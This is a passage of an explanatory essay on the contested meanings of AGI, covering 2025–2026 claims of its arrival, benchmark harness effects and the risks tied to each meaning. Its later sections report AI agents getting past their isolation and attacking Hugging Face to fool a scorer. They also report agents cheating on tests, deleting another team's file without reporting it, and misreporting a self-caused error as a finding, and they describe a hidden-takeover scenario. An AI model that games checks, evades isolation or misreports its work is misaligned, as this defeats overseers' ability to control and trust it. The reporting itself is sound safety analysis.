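| Automated coder | None, since it covers one job | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | None, since it covers one field | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
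| Superhuman AI researcher | None, since it covers one field | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Below 50% in 2027 |
| 99% automation of AI research and development | None, since it covers one field | METR, February 2026 | About 2032 |
| TED-AI | Superhuman, for cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | Beyond superhuman | Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 60% within three years of an automated coder |
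| Metaculus's stronger question | Human-level, with some robotics | Metaculus, September 2026 | February 2033 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Between human-level and superhuman, for non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Dangerous-agent, but with no requirement about goals | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | More likely than not by early 2036 |
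| AI takeover | Dangerous-agent | Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

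## 2025–2026: claims that AGI has arrived

Some people said AGI already existed while forecasters were still predicting when it would arrive. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). Instead of defining AGI, he told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He suggested that AGI, like pornography, might be something he knows when he sees it. He also doubted that its arrival would be much of an event, because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

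The next day, in a post quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a very wide range of topics. He didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI, and he conceded that quite simple questions could trick it. His claim was therefore about how well o3 answered questions, which is only part of what people do at work.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". He had hard evidence on his side, since François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 model, gives a score of 95.0% on the same test.

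In a correspondence that Milan published after Cowen's post, Andrew Conner questioned whether AGI could have an arrival date. He compared it to asking when machines first outperformed people at mechanical tasks. Machines are far better at digging holes and about as good at washing dishes, but people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner thought it would be meaningful to say that AI was better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, but he expected the boundary to be so blurred that perhaps nobody would notice the day it became true.

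According to Planned Obsolescence, policy analyst Dean Ball said around the end of 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. Cotra replied that Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine profitably. She didn't think better software around the model would fix this, because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

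Examples like the vending machine can go out of date quickly. Early in 2026 Todd argued that the best models were not AGI by any of four prominent definitions, and noted that they could not beat Pokémon, a game children finish. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one of the Pokémon games. Todd also cited organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which takes weeks and depends on other people. Long, open-ended work like this has remained a weakness for longer.

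### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The company's launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the term "AGI".

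In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He expected OpenAI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. This makes AGI a matter of opinion, much as the expert panel's question does by asking when most of its members would agree that AGI existed.

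Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared without qualification that "AGI has arrived". His post, reproduced by InfoQ (2026), also says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more are "coming online next". He did not define AGI. He had made the same claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, but that time he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that he did not mention this definition in September. An analyst told her that the test is hypothetical until someone builds such a company with an AI model, or an AI agent builds one alone.

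Creating a billion-dollar company, as a test of AGI, fits none of the three meanings. Hardly any human has done it, so a system could match people at nearly everything and still fail. A program might also pass by luck, with one popular product, and be able to do little else.

The people who disagreed with Brockman and Huang disputed different things. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A single example would refute a claim about all abilities, but not a claim about most of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by. Her objection is an equally good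 reason to reject Huang's announcement and any announcement that AGI hasn't arrived.

Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed earlier. They would take success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. One task is to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Most people could do others, such as mastering a new video game within hours. A system that passed would therefore have to be far better than the typical person at some of the tasks.

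The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, while it moved his music playlists from one service to another. He also looks for signs of AGI in real (after-inflation) interest rates, which by his rule of thumb should rise about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect. But according to a paper he cited, long-term US government bond yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This suggests that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but it is weak evidence about whether AI has reached human-level ability. Cowen could accept it without changing his mind about o3, since he never expected AGI to move markets much.

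Even veterans of the early AGI movement disagree about what "general" requires. Agüera y Arcas, who had already called the chatbots of 2023 AGI, told Musser that mastering language opens an unlimited range of other tasks. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel has used Astra and says it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark.

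Two later assessments defined AGI explicitly. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester says that Astra meets the first stage of a definition it published 13 months earlier. That stage requires little. On collaboration, for example, a system only has to ask questions to clarify its goals. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring an AI to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and points out that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many.

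Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects were being planned. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had produced it over a semester. He stopped before launch because he was not confident that Fable could run the business and give customers what they paid for.

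| Who and when | System | Definition given | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, April 2025 | o3 | None ("I know it when I see it") | Human-level, loosely |
| Ball, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI's: most economically valuable work | Human-level |
| Huang, March 2026 | Current AI | Able to create a $1 billion company | None |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Astra, or a model close to it | None fixed | Unclear |
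| Huang, September 2026 | Astra | None | Unclear |
| Forrester, after Astra's launch | Astra | First stage of its own scale | Human-level, with a low bar |
| Mollick, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Most experts, most intellectual tasks on a computer | Human-level ("almost") |

None of them claimed that a system was better than every human at every task, or that it had aims of its own.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

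The score people quoted most in support of Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games with no instructions. A player has to work out the goal and rules by exploring, then win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. An AI's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. This fits the foundation's definition of AGI, a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

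ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and controls what it remembers. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost, rounded) | OpenAI's adapter (cost, rounded) |
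|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

If a definition of AGI required 80% on this test, Astra would pass with one harness and fail with the other. The harness affects the score more than reasoning effort does. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points more than it does with maximum effort in the standard harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

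OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. Sol also lost its earliest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. If the games in Astra's test were about as hard, even Astra's lower score was above the average tester's.

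ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That harness treats every company's model alike, so it is the better way to compare models. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because people can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Brockman takes a similar view of memory in general. He says it is a detail whether a system stores what it learns inside the model or in written notes. But Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a missing ability. The 37-point gap shows how much the score depends on whether the surrounding software counts as part of the system.

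Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, so the same amount would have paid for about 1,450 human attempts.

The gap remains with newer models. According to results that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, so the choice of harness can also change which company appears to be ahead. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear endings.

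### Mathematics and ordinary work

In mathematics, AI now exceeds nearly every human. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, a famous result that Julia Stadlmann had recently improved to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI reduced the bound to 186. Within days of the claims by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

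An unreleased model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore cautions against crediting one system with what several have done. This distinction matters under the definition of Morris and colleagues, who grade one system at a time, but OpenAI's Charter arguably allows the abilities of several systems to be added together.

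The AGI Society, which grew out of Goertzel's research community, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and a challenge to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Its only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions, and that no test is generally accepted. So anyone who wants to declare or deny AGI can choose from many tests.

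OpenAI reports much lower scores for Astra on office work than on mathematics. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which it lists under computer use. Both were the highest scores for those tests in OpenAI's table. The table has no human scores, so these figures alone do not show that Astra is worse than people, since the tests may be very hard for experts too.

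The choice of tasks also affects these results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on it, despite being weak at software engineering. Selecting fields this way is sensible for tracking the frontier, but a test of whether AI can do "most economically valuable work" should also include the fields it omits.

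Epoch AI compared models with people more directly by testing the models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average of 65%.

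Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported this as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused it. A person would have to know the subject well to catch such an error, which reduces the time saved.

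Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach contractor level in analysing a data centre.

Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. This makes AI look weaker than it is. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models could continue to fail every task in the test while doing more and more of Epoch's work. The study also covers a single employer with demanding standards, and most people would fail its tasks too.

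Even so, these results show that AGI in the superhuman sense has not arrived, since the models fell short of ordinary employees on all of Epoch's tasks. The human-level meaning is harder to judge because it depends on the comparison. The best models probably match a typical adult on short mental tasks done on a computer, but the Epoch study is good evidence that they don't yet match trained specialists doing their own jobs unsupervised. Fable's 82% suggests that this gap is closing. On this evidence, Ball's claim about OpenAI's definition remains false, even for models released a year after Opus 4.5.

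### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For years, OpenAI had a contractual reason to be careful about using the term AGI. Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019 and gained the right to sell products based on its technology, but its licences did not cover AGI. OpenAI wrote in a published account of its structure that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. It presented this arrangement as one of the safeguards that put its mission ahead of investors' returns.

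The clause gave the companies opposite interests. A low bar for AGI would have let OpenAI cut Microsoft off early, while a high one would have protected Microsoft's investment. These interests help explain the reported threshold of $100 billion in profits, which matched the maximum profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. OpenAI could therefore declare AGI only once it had systems capable of earning enough to pay them in full.

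That is a reasonable condition for ending an investor's rights but a poor definition of intelligence, because profit depends on competition as well as ability. If a rival released an equally good model and forced prices down, a system that had qualified as AGI might no longer qualify, even though the system itself had not changed.

In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company declaring AGI by itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to judge by whether the world economy was growing at around 10%. This is a serious argument, and the test resembles Cotra's definition of transformative AI. It also suited Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology would have lasted until growth reached that level.

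OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, so OpenAI's board would no longer make the decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had confirmed the declaration and OpenAI had made the payments already due. The agreement did not settle what criteria the experts would use, and they would have faced all the disagreements that followed Astra's launch, with a great deal of money depending on their decision.

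They never had to decide, because the companies later amended the agreement again and removed the trigger. Siegler described the change as Microsoft getting rid of the clause while OpenAI regained some independence. At Astra's launch, Brockman mentioned the removal when he explained why he was not making a formal declaration.

### How far interest explains the claims

The timing fits the charge that commercial interest shapes how the word is used. OpenAI did not declare AGI while doing so could have cost Microsoft money and started a legal fight. Once a declaration had no contractual effect, OpenAI's president welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term". But the models also improved greatly over the same period, which would explain the timing equally well.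 If OpenAI had only wanted to profit from the word, it could have tried to declare AGI earlier and escape its obligations to Microsoft.

Huang's financial interest is clearer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers. Huang made the claim in reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has its campus. The day before, he had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's shares fell 2% when the market reopened.

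People's interests do not always predict their positions. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He had as much reason as Brockman to celebrate, but he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sceptics have interests too. ARC Prize needs a gap between AI and people for its next test to measure, and Marcus has a reputation as a critic to maintain. Cowen had no obvious stake in o3, yet his claim was among the boldest and least defined.

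A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false. Speakers have less room to follow their interests if they commit to a definition before seeing the results. Forrester did this, and anyone can compare Astra with its standard, though that standard was low. Huang had a standard in March but had stopped mentioning it by September.

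## 2025–2026: the risks and rules attached to each meaning

An announcement that AGI has arrived can alarm people for different reasons. Someone who takes AGI to mean human-level AI may worry about losing their job, while someone who takes it to mean a dangerous agent may worry about human extinction.

| Meaning of AGI | Harms people associate with it | How they would happen | Does the AI need aims of its own? |
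|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level | Job loss, misuse, concentrated power | People use cheap, capable machines that obey them | No |
| Superhuman | People can no longer check AI's work or compete with it | AI outperforms anyone who might supervise or oppose it | No |
| Dangerous-agent | Takeover, possibly extinction | AI pursues aims nobody intended and overcomes resistance | Yes |

### Harms from machines that obey

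Human-level AI threatens a job when it can do the work for less than the worker's pay, but the number of jobs lost also depends on demand. Suppose ten clerks spend 80% of their time on tasks that AI takes over. The remaining work would occupy two people, so eight clerks lose their jobs if customers want no more than before. If lower prices lead customers to order five times as much, all ten keep their jobs. Aguirre wrote in Keep the Future Human that AI of roughly average human ability had entered workplaces fairly smoothly, because using it was like having a smart but limited temp. He thought expert-level AI would do independent work that people could count on.

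In misuse, a person uses a machine's skill for a harmful purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected cheaper hacking skills to expose hospitals and water treatment plants to many more attacks. Aguirre imagines a crime syndicate using a full AGI to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once, while the police automate more slowly. In his companion example, the same kind of system, differing only in its owner's purpose, reads every new medical paper and designs treatment plans for several hospitals.

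AI can concentrate power by replacing the people rulers and companies now depend on, who can refuse to cooperate. Gubrud made this point about soldiers in 1997, and it also applies to clerks who leak documents and engineers who strike. If a plot to seize a government needs 10,000 participants, someone will probably refuse or talk, but the plot is much more likely to succeed if machines do most of the work and it needs only 50 people. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it takes control for itself, but can increase the risk that people use it to seize power, because an obedient machine will not refuse their orders.

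### When people cannot check or compete

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They describe superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the superhuman meaning. Their concerns range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so people can support the ban without agreeing that AI would try to take over.

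A threshold that covers nearly every task is hard to enforce when a system's abilities are uneven. A developer could point to a persistent weakness and deny that its system was superintelligent, even if the system could already defeat human resistance. A ban on *development* partly solves this problem because it covers work towards the threshold, but enforcers would still need signs of what a project was building before it got there.

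As AI improves, people lose the ability to check its work sooner in some fields than in others. When Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a finding, a knowledgeable person at Epoch could catch the error. If a system surpassed every expert, nobody would know more than it did and could catch its errors that way. In mathematics, though, a person can check a proof without being able to find it, and a simple program can verify each step. A plan for running a country cannot be tested this way. People might have to wait years to see whether it worked, and even then they would not know how the alternatives would have turned out.

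Competition can push people out of decisions they could still check. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "supremacy" for the point at which removing humans from a sector would increase its output. Chess has reached this point, because a player who teams up with a strong program can do no better than defer to the program on every move. If company management reached it too, firms that required human approval would lose business to firms that did not. People could gradually lose influence over the economy even if no AI sought power.

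In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI predict a much worse outcome. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what a system will pursue. Training that rewards success at long, difficult tasks favours systems that keep working around obstacles, and such systems behave as if they want things. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence whose wants were similarly far from its makers' intentions would put the resources people need to other uses, and people would lose any fight with it.

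The analogy with evolution is good evidence that training can miss its target, but weaker evidence that it must miss disastrously, because developers can test and retrain their systems and evolution had no equivalent step. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can make such corrections only while a system is too weak to take over, and that the corrections may fail when it becomes strong enough to have new options. Nobody has settled this disagreement by experiment, because a safe test cannot give a system a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares also need more than the superhuman meaning of AGI to reach their conclusion, because a system that outclasses everyone is fatal only if it has aims, its own or someone else's, that conflict with people's survival.

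### Why reliability can make an agent worse

Engineers usually treat reliability and common sense as safety features, because an unreliable medical system can harm a patient and one with no common sense may follow an instruction in an absurd way. But if an agent is hostile, people are safer when it makes mistakes. One comparison from the risk community is that you would be better off if the mobsters trying to kill you all had dementia.

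Suppose a hostile agent's plan has 50 steps, and people will discover and stop it if any step fails. If the agent completes each step 95% of the time, the plan has about an 8% chance of success (0.95^50). At 99.9% reliability, the chance is about 95%. The same improvement would make the agent far more useful for a legitimate project with 50 steps.

This example explains why people who use the dangerous-agent meaning aren't reassured when developers fix AI's obvious mistakes, though it doesn't make hostility more likely. Fixing the mistakes is good news if the remaining systems all have the aims people intended, but if some do not, the mistakes may have been an important protection.

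### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents behind the most serious known incident fell well short of AGI in the superhuman sense. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had worked out a way to communicate. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

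The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which the test's designers had not realised. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check *how* they got them. Most joined the attack to learn about that scorer so they could fool it. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

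Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She feared that another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. It might recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, until governments and armed forces depended on systems the operation controlled.

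Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale that runs from cheating to takeover. She also wrote that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or plan for the long term. Her scenario requires agents to go from wanting a passing score to wanting lasting control, which is a much larger aim.

One reader suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency", which is that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and hiding information helped it do so. This fits most of the evidence, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because Omohundro argued that almost any goal can give a system reasons to do things its makers never wanted, and here the goal was only a test score. It also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some helped the group when it brought them no benefit. At least one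 refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigation covered only one week and seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. People were already struggling to check what AI had done because there was so much of it, rather than because it was too clever for them to understand.

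In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July attack was a far more serious example of the behaviour METR had found, but it was not clearly an attempt to gain long-term power.

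### How often agents cheat

Cheating to pass a test is common well beyond this incident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in every one of its tests of AI ability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

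*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

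Astra is among the most capable public models, so these results don't suggest that cheating simply increases with ability. They also show why a definition of AGI based on ability misses an important difference, since two systems that could do the same jobs might cheat at very different rates.

The average doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A model with a rate of 4% might cheat in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. Even a very low rate matters if people use the model enough. At 0.8%, the agent would cheat in 8,000 of a million similar runs.

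A model's rate of reward hacking may also change with its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents could see their teammates' earlier work, and Vaid varied whether that work included a cheat.

- When the record was empty, and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round.
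- After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely did so alone.
- After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.
- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

These results help explain how an agent that behaves well alone could join a large group in misconduct. Rules about a single system's ability would miss this danger, because the agents' behaviour can change while their abilities stay the same.

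Cheating is still very different from trying to take over. An agent that deletes a file to finish sooner may be careless and easy to catch. One that wanted lasting power might avoid cheating in tests to gain people's trust, so a low cheating rate doesn't prove a model is safe. There is some evidence linking small and large misconduct. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). How far this extends towards seeking long-term control is unknown.

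### A danger from one superhuman skill

AI can also become dangerous through one exceptional skill. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics but do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, a change that had been several years away.

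Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an earlier case, in which researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but the December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on now.

A program that could do nothing except find such flaws would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, even if it had no goals. The findings therefore show that the harm would depend on one skill. However, the models involved had broader abilities, and they may have needed those abilities to make the discoveries.

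The cryptography findings are also weak evidence about takeover. Researchers were looking for weaknesses and promptly told the US government what they had found. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. The ability to break codes would help an agent trying to seize computers, but the findings give no reason to think any model has that aim.

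### Intelligence without agency

If danger comes from combining intelligence with goals, developers could try to build intelligent systems without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes one, called "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities, but it would not act in the world to achieve goals. People could use it for research or to check an agent's proposed actions. A safeguard would block any action that Scientist AI judged too likely to cause serious harm.

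The proposal aims for a system that fits the superhuman meaning of AGI but not the dangerous-agent one. Some of the harms in the human-level row would remain, since a malicious person could ask it dangerous questions. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore need rules for how people use the system as well as a way to build it. If the system were used as a check on agents, it would depend on accurate estimates of harm, which are hardest to get for actions nobody has tried.

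Aguirre identifies three properties whose initials spell AGI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with high levels of all three the most dangerous and wants the strictest controls on them. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent but narrow, and does not act by itself. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is general and perhaps intelligent, but has little autonomy unless people connect it to tools. Aguirre wants developers to concentrate on "tool AI", which stays under guaranteed human control.

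His scheme separates properties that most definitions of AGI combine, which gives regulators more detail than a single threshold. But autonomy is much easier to add than the other two, because a company can often turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and letting it continue without approval. Regulators would have to reassess the chatbot after every such change. The evidence from 2026 also suggests that systems lacking one or more of the three properties need close attention. The cryptographic findings required exceptional ability in only one field, and criminals could exploit them without an autonomous or general system.

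The argument that companies should build non-agentic systems is stronger than the argument that such systems will prevail. Companies sell agents because customers want finished work and place less value on an answer that someone still has to act on. Bengio and Aguirre can show that intelligence and agency are separable, but keeping them separate would require companies to give up profitable products, or governments to force them to.

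### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that AI has no threshold of ability at which its effects suddenly appear. The first nuclear explosion was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences, but nothing comparable has to happen when AI passes a test of general ability. Companies still have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and persuade customers to trust it, and such changes took decades with earlier technologies.

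They also distinguish a system's ability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. Google DeepMind's levels similarly grade autonomy separately from performance. On this view, governments should concentrate on how people deploy AI, because even a very capable system gains power only through permissions and connections. If people instead define AGI by its economic effect, nobody will recognise it until long after that effect has begun, which is too late for a warning.

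Their objection to a single threshold fits the evidence well. The attack on Hugging Face happened although there was no agreement that AGI had arrived, and the announcements of AGI in September had no immediate effect on the economy. But a slow transition across the economy does not rule out a fast one inside AI companies. An AI that automates AI research would start work at the company that built it, where the staff already know how to use it and the company doesn't have to persuade outside customers. That is why several of the forecasters discussed earlier care more about automating AI research than about AGI.

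The July attack also gives reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in limits on deployment. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they got around the isolation. A limit on power protects people only while it holds, which depends partly on whether the system can break it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better security would have prevented the attack, in which case the right response is to improve security rather than wait for AGI.

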